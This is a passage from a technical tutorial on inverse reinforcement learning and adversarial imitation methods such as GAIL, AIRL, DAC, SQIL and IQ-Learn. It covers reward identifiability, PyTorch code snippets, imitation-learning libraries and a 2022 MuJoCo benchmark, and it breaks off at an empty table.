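Guided cost learning, which Gleave and Toyer describe, avoids both requirements by estimating the learner's feature expectations from rollouts. After each change to the reward, it improves its policy with a few steps of reinforcement learning. This policy is not yet the best one for the current reward, so the program weights each rollout τ by exp(r(τ))/q(τ), where q(τ) is the probability that the policy would produce τ. The derivation assumes a deterministic environment. GAIL and AIRL also train their policy by reinforcement learning, but their reward comes from a classifier.

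### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Even if we know the expert's policy completely, many different reward functions could explain it. In the simplest case, they differ only by a constant. When episodes have a fixed length, adding 5 to every reward raises every episode's total by the same amount, so it doesn't change any decision.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it changes the maximum entropy policy. Doubling the weight in the two-route example from 1.39 to 2.77 raises the predicted share of paved drives from 80% to 94%. However, the scale can be inferred from behaviour only because the model fixes the weight of the randomness bonus at 1. If that weight is an unknown λ, the data determine only θ/λ, because doubling both the driver's preference θ and λ leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

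Potential-based shaping is harder to spot. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that the optimal policy stays the same in every environment if the reward changes to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ assigns any number to each state. Suppose Φ is 5 for a bridge and 0 elsewhere. The driver now receives 5γ for reaching the bridge and loses 5 on leaving it one step later. The loss has one more factor of γ in the discounted total, so the two cancel exactly. Over a whole trajectory, all the intermediate potentials cancel in this way. Only the potential of the starting state remains, which no action can change. One reward function seems to value the bridge and the other does not, yet both lead to the same behaviour. Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping leaves the soft policy unchanged too.

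Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward that fits a given soft policy in a single known environment. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces the policy π and has v as its value function. There are no other solutions. In the two-route example, v = 0 gives rewards of log 0.8 = −0.22 and log 0.2 = −1.61, which again differ by 1.39. On a grid with 16,384 cells and four actions, the reward has 65,536 entries. The policy determines 49,152 of them, leaving one free number per cell.

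This formula contains the transition probabilities of the old environment, which causes problems when the environment changes. Suppose a left turn leads to the bridge, and the inferred reward includes a bonus for turning left and an equal penalty for leaving the bridge. In the original town, the two cancel. After roadworks, the left turn leads to a dead end, and a learner that maximises this reward may still turn left because it collects the bonus without incurring the penalty. A bonus for reaching the bridge would not have caused this problem.

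Limiting the reward to a few features removes much of this freedom. For instance, the single feature for the paved route cannot represent a constant, so 1.39 is the only weight that fits. Demonstrations can also leave the reward ambiguous because, as Gleave and Toyer point out, rewards may differ in ways that matter only in states the expert never visited.

### Several experts with the same reward

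The main difficulty is separating the expert's immediate reward from the reward it expects later. Cao and colleagues proved that observing two experts with the same reward but different environments or discount factors is usually enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Each expert's policy limits the reward to the family above, with its own unknown value function. The true reward belongs to both families, so setting the two formulas equal gives S × A linear equations for the 2S unknown values.

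Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test that a program can run. For each action, it places the matrices I − γ₁P₁ and I − γ₂P₂ side by side, then stacks the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2S − 1:

```python
def identifiable(P1, g1, P2, g2):
    S, A, _ = P1.shape
    I = torch.eye(S)
    rows = [torch.cat([I - g1 * P1[:, a],
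                       I - g2 * P2[:, a]], dim=1)
            for a in range(A)]
    return torch.linalg.matrix_rank(torch.cat(rows)) == 2 * S - 1
```

In the two-room example, with "stay" and "switch" as the actions, the required rank is 3. Two experts with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 give a rank of 3, so their behaviour determines the reward. If both discount factors are 0.9, the rank is 2, because the second expert adds nothing new. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reward is not identifiable if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward.

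The test is reliable only when the transition probabilities are exact, because small random errors in estimated probabilities can raise the rank and make an unidentifiable reward look identifiable. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the equations are to error by dividing the largest singular value of the matrix by the second smallest. If the ratio is very large, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

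A single expert's behaviour is sometimes enough to identify the reward. A finite horizon helps, because an expert with one step left considers only the immediate reward, while an expert with more time also considers the future. Suppose the environment is deterministic, the expert can stay in the starting state, and every other state is at most d moves away. Cao and colleagues showed that a horizon of d + 1 steps is then long enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward does not change over time and the learner knows any final reward. A reward that depends only on the state can also be identifiable from a single expert, under a condition on how much the actions' effects differ.

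In other cases, no number of experts is enough to infer the reward. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any environment with a variable that develops independently of everything else, such as the weather. A driver may love or hate sunny days but cannot cause them, so the driver's choices contain no evidence of this preference.

This ambiguity is harmless, because a learner that misjudges how much the driver enjoys sunshine still chooses the right route. Rolland and colleagues therefore also derived conditions under which a reward inferred from two experts leads to an optimal policy in a third environment, even if the inferred reward is not the true one. All these results assume that the experts follow the soft policy for their reward exactly. An expert with systematic biases introduces further ambiguity, which additional environments may not remove.

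## Adversarial imitation: GAIL and AIRL

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning compares the expert with the learner using hand-chosen features, and in its original form it solves a planning problem after every change to the reward. Adversarial imitation replaces these features with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The discriminator's output serves as the learner's reward, and training alternates between the discriminator and the learner's policy network.

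### Matching state-action pairs

Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from the occupancy measure, the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γ^t P(sₜ = s | π)

A policy's expected total cost is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of its occupancy measure ρ(s, a) times the pair's cost. A learner with the expert's occupancy measure ρ* therefore has the same expected cost as the expert under any cost function, not only those that a few chosen features can express.

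They proved that inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the cost function, followed by reinforcement learning, returns a policy that matches ρ* exactly. With a finite set of demonstrations, exact matching is no use, because most pairs never occur in the recordings and the learner would have to avoid them all. GAIL instead minimises a smoother measure of the difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, through a game between the policy and the discriminator D:

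min over π, max over D: E_π*[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. H is the causal entropy from the previous section, and Ho and Ermon set its weight λ to zero in all but one of their tasks.

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is D = ρ*/(ρ* + ρ). If a pair makes up 8% of the expert's data and 2% of the learner's, D is 0.8. D falls if the learner produces the pair more often. Once the two occupancy measures are equal, D is 0.5 everywhere.

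The meaning of D varies between papers and programs. Ho and Ermon defined it as the probability that the pair came from the learner and used log D as a cost. According to the documentation of the PyTorch library imitation, its code does the opposite, so that D = 1 means "expert". *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) uses the first convention for its training objective and the second for its rewards. A programmer who mixes the two will reward the learner for behaving unlike the expert. A programmer can check for this by comparing the average D on expert and learner pairs after a few updates. Under the second convention, the expert's should be higher.

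### One training cycle

Each cycle of GAIL has four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its state-action pairs.
2. Train the discriminator on equal numbers of expert pairs, labelled 1, and learner pairs, labelled 0.
3. Give each learner pair a reward calculated from the discriminator's output.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on these rewards.

In PyTorch, steps 2 and 3 are short:

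```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

def discriminator_step(disc, optimizer, expert, learner):
    x = torch.cat([expert, learner])       # rows of [state, action]
    y = torch.cat([torch.ones(len(expert)),
                   torch.zeros(len(learner))])
    logits = disc(x).squeeze(1)
    loss = F.binary_cross_entropy_with_logits(logits, y)
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()
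    optimizer.step()
    return loss.item()

@torch.no_grad()
def gail_reward(disc, learner):
    return F.softplus(disc(learner).squeeze(1))   # -log(1 - D)
```

The network `disc` outputs a single logit h, with no final sigmoid, so D = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). The reward −log(1 − D) equals log(1 + e^h), so computing it with softplus avoids rounding errors when D is close to 1. Discrete actions need one-hot encoding. In TensorFlow, `tf.nn.sigmoid_cross_entropy_with_logits` and `tf.nn.softplus` do the same calculations.

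The discriminator's loss behaves differently from the loss in cloning. A value near log 2 ≈ 0.69 means that the discriminator cannot tell the learner's data from the expert's, either because the learner imitates well or because the discriminator has not learned anything yet. A value near zero means that it separates them almost perfectly, which leaves little variation in the reward to guide the policy.

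Only step 4 needs a full reinforcement learning algorithm. Suppose the car has drifted onto the verge, where the expert never drove. Every action there has a low D, so the immediate reward is about the same for all of them. Steering back is better because it leads to higher rewards once the car is back on the road. Reinforcement learning estimates these later rewards and credits them to the earlier action. GAIL can therefore learn recoveries that no expert has demonstrated or labelled, but it has to find them by trial and error.

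Gradients estimated from rollouts are noisy, so Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Stable Baselines' *Source code for stable_baselines.gail.model* defines GAIL as a subclass of TRPO.

In Ho and Ermon's experiments on a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On a simple reaching task, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. Each demonstration contained only about 50 state-action pairs. Kostrikov and colleagues, who also kept only every twentieth step, note that this makes imitation harder and that cloning competes with GAIL when given the full recordings.

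### Rewards for staying alive

Three common rewards all increase with D but have different signs:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), used in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D − log(1 − D), used in AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |

The sign of the reward matters only when episodes can differ in length. Many simulated robots' episodes end when the robot falls over, which implicitly gives a reward of zero for the remaining time. With D = 0.5 everywhere and γ = 0.99, a robot that never falls collects a discounted total of 69 under the first reward and −69 under the third, while one that falls at the first step collects 0.69 or −0.69. The first reward therefore favours staying upright and the third favours falling at once, whatever the demonstrations contain.

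Kostrikov and colleagues measured this effect by using no demonstrations and leaving the discriminator untrained, so that it output 0.5 for every pair. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, a simulated hopping robot still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behavioural cloning. Ho and Ermon's GAIL used this reward, so some of its success on walking and hopping tasks may have come from the survival bonus rather than imitation.

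The same bonus does harm when the expert finishes quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. Another policy moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. The best discriminator between the two gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the move to the goal, and D = 0 for the move back. With γ = 0.99, the rewards are:

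- expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78
- detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 ≈ 2.44

The detour scores higher even though the discriminator correctly identifies the backward move as one the expert never makes. Kostrikov and colleagues found this failure on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible. With 600 human demonstrations and the standard GAIL reward, the arm did not learn the task at all.

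AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training most rewards are negative because the discriminator easily recognises an untrained policy. This bias may lead the learner to end episodes early.

The remedy is to let the discriminator learn a reward for the end of an episode. The program adds an absorbing state to both the learner's episodes and the demonstrations. Each episode enters this state when it ends and never leaves, and an extra input is 1 in this state and 0 elsewhere. If D is 0.5 everywhere, falling and staying upright now earn the same total reward. If only the learner falls, D is low in the absorbing state, and the learner loses reward by falling. With this change, the arm learned the reaching task quickly from the same human demonstrations.

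The bias can also change which method wins a comparison. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) compared GAIL with their own method, SQIL, on the Atari game Breakout, where the simulator signalled the end of an episode after each lost life. GAIL beat SQIL, but lost to it when the bias was removed.

Kostrikov and colleagues also reduced the number of environment steps GAIL needs, which could reach 25 million. GAIL trains its policy with TRPO, an on-policy algorithm that learns only from rollouts of the current policy and then discards them. Their version, DAC, uses an off-policy algorithm, which stores all past experience in a replay buffer and reuses it. This cut the number of steps by a factor of about ten on average. As a result of this reuse, the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies instead of the current one. A correction for this exists in theory,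 but it is hard to estimate, and DAC worked well without it.

### How AIRL recovers a reward

When GAIL succeeds, D is 0.5 for every pair, so its final reward is a constant and cannot be used to train a new policy. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by building the learner's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Only f is trainable here, and the program fills in π(a | s) from the current policy. Since 1 − D = π(a | s) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)), the denominators cancel in the policy's reward:

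log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

Summed over a trajectory, this is the maximum causal entropy objective from the previous section, with f as the reward. Fu and colleagues also showed that, when the policy is optimal for the current f, the discriminator's loss has the same gradient as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Training the discriminator therefore fits the reward without solving a planning problem at every step.

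In the earlier example, the driver takes the paved route on 80% of drives. If the learner starts at 50%, the best discriminator for the paved route is D = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), which requires exp f = 0.8. For the unpaved route, exp f = 0.2. The policy's rewards are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, so the learner shifts towards the paved route. When it reaches 80%, both rewards are zero and D is 0.5, as in GAIL. But f still has the values log 0.8 and log 0.2, which differ by 1.39, the same difference as with maximum entropy.

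In general, this f converges to log π*(a | s), the logarithm of the expert's action probability. As a reward, that amounts to an instruction to copy the expert's actions, and it can fail when the environment changes, like the bonus for turning left towards a bridge that roadworks have cut off. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g and a potential-based shaping term:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

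Both g and h are neural networks. The network h can absorb the shaping, which leaves g free to represent the underlying reward. The code needs only a different logit:

```python
def airl_logits(g, h, s, s_next, log_pi, gamma=0.99):
    f = g(s) + gamma * h(s_next) - h(s)
    return f.squeeze(1) - log_pi.detach()
```

These logits go into the same binary cross-entropy as before, and they are also the policy's rewards. The program needs `log_pi` for the expert's actions as well as the learner's, so the policy must be able to return the probability of any given action. To train a new policy in a changed environment, the designer keeps g and discards both h and the old policy.

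### When the learned reward transfers

Fu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, g equals the true reward and h equals the expert's value function, each up to a constant. The true reward and g must depend only on the state, the environment must be deterministic, and training must reach the optimum. The environment must also be what they call decomposable, meaning that chains of links connect all its states. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step.

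A robot that must move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step violates this last condition. Each move takes it to a square of the opposite colour, so no link connects black squares to white ones. An inferred reward could then include a bonus for white squares and a matching penalty for black ones. These cancel while the robot has to keep moving, but a new robot that can stand still would stay on a white square and collect the bonus forever. If the original robot could also stand still, all the squares would be linked, which would rule out this reward.

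Fu and colleagues also proved that the restriction to states is necessary for such a guarantee. If the true reward depends only on the state, an inferred reward that works under all possible dynamics must also depend only on the state. A g that receives only the state cannot directly represent preferences about actions, such as a preference for using little energy. On a simulated running robot with unchanged dynamics, AIRL's score fell from 1,840 to 892 when the reward could depend only on the state.

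In a small random environment with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than random when the transition probabilities changed. In a second test, the learner had to reach a goal in a maze whose opening moved from the left to the right after training. The new policy consistently reached the goal only with the state-only reward.

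In the third test, Fu and colleagues inferred a reward from a four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward made the robot turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward. The policy GAIL had learned before the change scored −59 and failed to move the robot forwards. The inferred reward therefore captured the goal well enough to produce a new gait, but performance was far below what the true reward allowed. All the experts in these experiments were trained policies, so the results do not show whether rewards inferred from people transfer as well.

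### Which choices matter

Adversarial methods combine many design choices, and papers often change several at once. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to separate the effects of these choices in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021). They randomly varied more than 50 choices on ten tasks, which covered five walking or running robots and a five-fingered hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept. They measured average performance over the course of training, which favoured methods that learn quickly.

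Handling the end of episodes correctly was crucial. On the five tasks whose episodes could end early, the reward −log(1 − D) did much better than the others, but this advantage disappeared when an absorbing state was added. The three off-policy algorithms needed far less practice than PPO, a nearly on-policy successor to TRPO, and did about as well as each other.

Normalising the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm. It helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so it is one of the first settings to test on a new task.

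The best discriminators were small, with a single hidden layer. Without regularisation inside the network, they worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, since a discriminator that memorises the demonstrations gives the learner a poor reward. Spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix to limit how sharply the output can change, was the best regulariser overall. Dropout and weight decay did about as well as the gradient penalty, a method designed for adversarial training that penalises steep changes in the discriminator's output. On the four easiest tasks, results were excellent without any regulariser, although an earlier study with a single configuration had concluded that the gradient penalty was necessary. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, includes the gradient penalty but leaves it off by default.

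Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up GAIL significantly, but Orsini and colleagues found very little benefit on most tasks. The cloned policy started well but soon deteriorated, because the first updates relied on a discriminator and a value network that were still random. Training these two networks before the first policy update might preserve more of the benefit.

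AIRL's changes to the discriminator did not speed up imitation. The shaping term made little difference, and subtracting log π made imitation worse, mainly because it worked badly with an off-policy algorithm. AIRL's extra structure is therefore worth using only when the designer needs the learned reward.

The ranking of methods also depended on who gave the demonstrations. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), was best for demonstrations from trained policies, while −log(1 − D) was best for human demonstrations. With human demonstrations, it also helped to use more regularisation and a smaller discriminator, and to give the discriminator only states, not actions.

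Orsini and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the two rewards penalise visiting states the expert never visited. With a perfect discriminator, AIRL's penalty is unlimited, while the penalty implied by GAIL's objective is always finite. The people in these recordings decided when the task was finished, but the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the learner could not match the demonstrations exactly. An unlimited penalty for mismatches may then have done more harm than good. The human data came from only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, so this ranking may not hold for other tasks. It does show that testing only with demonstrations from trained agents can favour the wrong method.

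Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) still described GAIL's training as "often brittle and unstable" in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, which uses diffusion models for the reward. In *On Discovering Algorithms For Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and Paruchuri (2025) divide adversarial imitation into two steps. The discriminator first estimates the ratio x = ρ*/ρ, which equals D/(1 − D), and a formula then turns this ratio into a reward, which is log(1 + x) in GAIL and log x in AIRL. They argue that most research has gone into estimating the ratio and too little into choosing the formula. The results on episode endings and human demonstrations support this argument, since in both cases changing only the formula changed which method did best.

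### SQIL: constant rewards

Reddy and colleagues asked whether the learned reward is necessary at all. Their method, SQIL (soft Q imitation learning), gives every demonstrated transition a reward of 1 and every transition from the learner's own practice a reward of 0. It stores both in a replay buffer and draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations. A network Q then minimises the squared error in the soft Bellman equation:

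(Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′))²

V and the policy follow from Q as in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. On the verge, every action has a reward of 0, but steering back has a higher Q because it leads to states with a high V. The learner can learn this without first reaching a demonstrated state by chance, because the buffer contains the demonstrations from the start.

As the learner improves, it fills the buffer with expert-like transitions that have a reward of 0. If it reproduces the expert perfectly, the same action has a reward of 1 in half of the batch and 0 in the other half, for an average of 0.5. Without the fixed half of demonstrations, this average would fall towards zero. Reddy and colleagues recommend stopping when the error stops falling.

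The SQIL paper tested recovery in a car racing game with images as input. The demonstrations began with the car facing along the track, while the learner started at a right angle to it. SQIL scored 375, compared with 480 for the expert, −45 for behavioural cloning and −97 for GAIL. When the car started in the usual position, cloning nearly matched the expert and GAIL still failed, which suggests that GAIL's problem was training a discriminator on images. On low-dimensional walking and running tasks, SQIL and GAIL did about equally well.

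In a lunar landing game with an unfamiliar starting position, SQIL landed successfully in 89% of episodes. This fell to 12% without practice data and to 41% with γ = 0, which removes all information about later states. SQIL has not been proven to match the expert's occupancy measure, even with unlimited demonstrations, and it does not infer a reward.

### IQ-Learn: one network for policy and reward

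Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, also train a single network Q, but they recover a reward from it. The soft Bellman equation usually gives Q from a known reward. Rearranged, it gives the reward from a known Q:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

The same Q also determines the policy, π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The adversarial game between a policy and a reward therefore becomes an ordinary maximisation over Q, which has no local maxima if Q can be any function. One version, which needs no practice in the environment, minimises this average over the demonstrations:

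−log π(a | s) + r(s, a)²/(4α)

The first term is the log loss of behavioural cloning. The second penalises large rewards and, because r depends on V(s′), links the value of each state to the next one. The constant α controls its strength. For discrete actions, the PyTorch code is:

```python
def iq_loss(q, s, a, s_next, done, gamma=0.99, alpha=0.5):
    Q = q(s)
    V = Q.logsumexp(dim=1)
    Q_a = Q.gather(1, a[:, None]).squeeze(1)
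    V_next = (1 - done) * q(s_next).logsumexp(dim=1)
    r = Q_a - gamma * V_next
    return (V - Q_a + r ** 2 / (4 * alpha)).mean()
```

`V - Q_a` is the log loss, and `done` is 1 for transitions that end an episode. An online version, in which the learner also acts in the environment, replaces part of this loss with an estimate from a mixture of expert and learner transitions. For continuous actions, the sum over actions in V has no simple formula, so the program also trains a separate policy network.

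Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn on five simulated robots, with one demonstration per task. It came close to the expert on all five, including a humanoid on which GAIL and DAC failed. How far GAIL and DAC fall behind IQ-Learn on the humanoid may depend on tuning, because Orsini and colleagues found that adversarial methods need a well-regularised discriminator on some tasks, including the humanoid.

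On the hopping robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, but they have the form that Cao and colleagues derived, which depends on the original environment's transition probabilities. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents simple transfer to a new environment.

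## Software libraries and how their implementations perform

The short loops in earlier sections are enough for cloning and DAgger, but adversarial imitation also needs a full reinforcement learning algorithm, which few people write themselves. Four libraries supply ready-made code:

| Library | Runs on | Imitation methods | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| imitation | PyTorch with Stable-Baselines3 | Cloning, DAgger, GAIL, AIRL, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, SQIL (beta) | 1.0.1, January 2025 |
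| TorchRL | PyTorch | Losses for cloning, diffusion policies, ACT and GAIL | 0.13.0, 2026 |
| LeRobot | PyTorch | ACT, diffusion policies, large pre-trained policies, human corrections | 0.6.0, July 2026 |
| TF-Agents | TensorFlow 2.15 | Cloning | 0.19.0, April 2024 or earlier |

### imitation

The library imitation comes from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and has the widest range of algorithms. In the paper *imitation*, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) present the library mainly as a source of reliable baselines, because a new method can look good by beating a badly implemented old one. Automated tests cover 98% of the library's code. It uses Stable-Baselines3, a PyTorch library, for reinforcement learning.

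All the algorithms inherit from a common base class, so one set of scripts can train and compare them. GAIL and AIRL also share a class called `AdversarialTrainer` and differ only in the discriminator. In outline, with simplified names:

```python
class AdversarialTrainer:
    def cycle(self, expert):
        learner = self.rl.collect_rollouts()
        self.update_discriminator(expert, learner)  # uses self.logits
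        self.rl.update(learner, self.reward(learner))

class GAIL(AdversarialTrainer):
    def logits(self, b):
        return self.disc(b.s, b.a)
    def reward(self, b):
        return F.softplus(self.logits(b))

class AIRL(AdversarialTrainer):
    def logits(self, b):
        return self.f(b.s, b.a, b.s_next) - b.log_pi
    def reward(self, b):
        return self.logits(b)
```

The reinforcement learning algorithm, `self.rl`, can be replaced. Older libraries often made GAIL a subclass of one algorithm, such as TRPO, so changing the algorithm meant rewriting much of the code. The shared class also helps with debugging, because GAIL and AIRL use the same training cycle. If GAIL works on a task and AIRL fails, the fault is probably in AIRL's discriminator or settings.

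The first release of imitation, in May 2020, ran on TensorFlow 1. HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases* page lists a "Final TF1 release" from September 2020, and the first PyTorch release followed in March 2021. Version 1.0.0, in October 2023, added both SQIL and tuned settings, and replaced the simulation interface Gym with its successor, Gymnasium. The latest version in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of imitation* is 1.0.1, which fixed a bug on machines with several graphics processors.

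As of June 2026, the imitation repository had last changed on 7 January 2025, although its documentation still describes the library as "in active development". The code remains useful as a baseline and as a readable reference. New projects that use it should pin their dependency versions, since imitation might not be updated to support later ones.

### TorchRL and LeRobot

TorchRL 0.13.0 added a cloning loss, `BCLoss`, along with the ACT network and its loss for action chunks. According to PyTorch's *BCLoss* page, the loss is the average of −log π(a | s) over the expert's actions, as in the derivation of behavioural cloning. It works with any policy object that can return its action distribution. In the hand-written PyTorch loop, these lines would replace the mean squared error:

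```python
loss_fn = BCLoss(actor)
loss_fn.select_out_keys("loss_bc")      # once, before the loop
loss = loss_fn(observation=s, action=a) # for every batch
```

PyTorch's *DiffusionBCLoss* provides the noise-prediction loss for diffusion policies. TorchRL suits programmers who want to assemble their own training program from tested parts.

Hugging Face's LeRobot lets users control a real robot arm by hand, record demonstrations, and train and run a policy. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026), in *LEROBOT*, describe its policies as pure PyTorch code and say the cheapest supported arm costs about €225. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* recommends ACT as a first policy. ACT has 52 million parameters, takes 211 megabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card and can work well with about 50 demonstrations, but each ACT policy learns a single task and needs retraining if the experimental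 conditions change. The pre-trained model π₀ can learn many tasks, but it has 3.5 billion parameters and takes 13.3 gigabytes.

LeRobot 0.6.0 came out on 7 July 2026 and supports PyTorch 2.7 to 2.11. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) describes a new command, `lerobot-rollout`, with a mode for recording human corrections. A person watches the policy run and presses a key or foot pedal when it goes wrong. If the demonstration arm has motors, it first moves to match the robot's pose so that the robot doesn't jerk during the takeover. The person then demonstrates the correction and hands control back. The program marks every frame of the correction with an intervention flag, and the designer can use the recording in the next round of training.

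The option is `--strategy.type=dagger`, but the procedure is closer to HG-DAgger because the person decides when to intervene. As in HG-DAgger, the robot therefore gets no label for a mistake the person overlooks. If a data set also contains frames in which the policy was in control, the training program can use the flag to leave them out, so that the policy does not learn from its own mistakes.

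LeRobot changes quickly, which is a drawback for long projects. Version 0.6.0 replaced NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, a large pre-trained policy, with N1.7, so anyone who needs the older model has to stay on LeRobot 0.5.1.

### TensorFlow

TensorFlow's *tf_agents.agents.BehavioralCloningAgent* page documents the cloning class in TF-Agents, TensorFlow's reinforcement learning library. For discrete actions, the default loss is the cross-entropy, and for continuous actions it is the squared error. If the network outputs a distribution over continuous actions, the default loss compares the expert's action with a random sample from that distribution. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected loss is

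E[(a − μ − σz)²] = (a − μ)² + σ²

where z is standard Gaussian noise. Training therefore pushes σ towards zero, however widely the expert's actions vary. The log loss would instead make σ match the size of the errors. A programmer who wants to learn σ has to supply a different loss through the `loss_fn` argument.

TF-Agents also has PPO and SAC, a common off-policy algorithm. Either could train a GAIL policy, but the documentation does not list GAIL, AIRL or DAgger. The newest stable release on the Python Package Index is 0.19.0, which TensorFlow's *Module* (2024), a page of version information, already listed on 26 April 2024. The project's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, match this release to TensorFlow 2.15 and require a setting that switches back to Keras 2.

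TensorFlow had reached version 2.21 by March 2026. In *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*, Kuppala and Witcher (2026) announced that Google would "exclusively focus" on security and bug fixes, dependency updates and critical fixes from the community. They do not list TF-Agents among the projects this commitment covers. They recommend Keras 3, JAX and PyTorch for new work on generative AI.

Hand-written TensorFlow training loops for cloning and DAgger are still a reasonable choice in an existing TensorFlow project, because they need only the core library. For adversarial imitation, PyTorch saves a lot of work. Anyone who needs Google's software only to run the finished policy on a small device can train the policy in PyTorch and convert it for LiteRT, TensorFlow Lite's successor, which Google still develops.

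Much of the older imitation learning code uses TensorFlow 1, including OpenAI Baselines, Stable Baselines 2 and the original AIRL program. The original GAIL program used the older framework Theano. TensorFlow 1 programs build a graph of operations first and run it later in a session, so they need substantial changes to run in the style of TensorFlow 2. Stable-Baselines3 dropped its predecessor's imitation algorithms in favour of the `imitation` library.

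### The 2022 benchmark

Gleave and colleagues tested four of imitation's algorithms on five simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Ant has four legs, Half Cheetah and Walker have two, Hopper has one, and Swimmer moves like a snake. They trained each method five times with different random seeds and collected about 50 trajectories in each run. The table gives the average total reward and its 95% confidence interval:

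| | Ant | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −356 ± 22 | −272 ± 36 | −60 ± 59 | 1 ± 7 | −22 ± 63 |
| Expert | 2408 ± 110 | 3465 ± 162 | 2631 ± 19 | 298 ± 1 | 2673 ± 112 |
| Cloning | 1953 ± 123 | 3446 ± 130 | 2243 ± 20 | 283 ± 1 | 2512 ± 86 |
| DAgger | 2321 ± 127 | 4172 ± 104 | 442 ± 9 | 289 ± 2 | 2669 ± 110 |
| GAIL | 2126 ± 119 | 3010 ± 157 | 2671 ± 27 | 294 ± 2 | 2643 ± 98 |
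| AIRL | −110 ± 37 | 3444 ± 189 | 2675 ± 24 | 276 ± 6 | 722 ± 81 |

Most results were close to the expert's, and behavioural cloning did well on every task. GAIL was the most consistent method on Hopper, Swimmer and Walker. DAgger's results on Hopper and Half Cheetah stood out, as did AIRL's on Ant and Walker.

DAgger's score on Hopper is the most surprising. It is a fifth of behavioural cloning's, even though DAgger normally starts with a cloned policy and then adds more labels. The narrow interval shows that all five runs failed to a similar degree, so the cause was probably something they shared, such as a setting, rather than an unlucky seed. Gleave and colleagues note that DAgger's inventors did not test it on Hopper and suggest that the algorithm may perform badly there.

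They offer the same explanation for AIRL's results on Walker. Fu and colleagues had reported good results for AIRL on Ant, but they used a modified version of the robot, while the benchmark used the standard one.

Gleave and colleagues do not explain how DAgger beat the expert on Half Cheetah by 20%. The confidence intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The expert may have chosen its actions partly at random when they scored it, and the learner may have averaged out this randomness. Alternatively, the expert that labelled the states may have been better than the one in the table. Scoring the labelling expert again, with and without random actions, would test both ideas.

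imitation's *Benchmark Summary* gives later results from ten runs per task, with newer versions of the environments. To compare them with the 2022 results, we can put both on a scale where random actions score 0% and the expert scores 100%:

normalised score = (score − random) / (expert − random)

| | Ant | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
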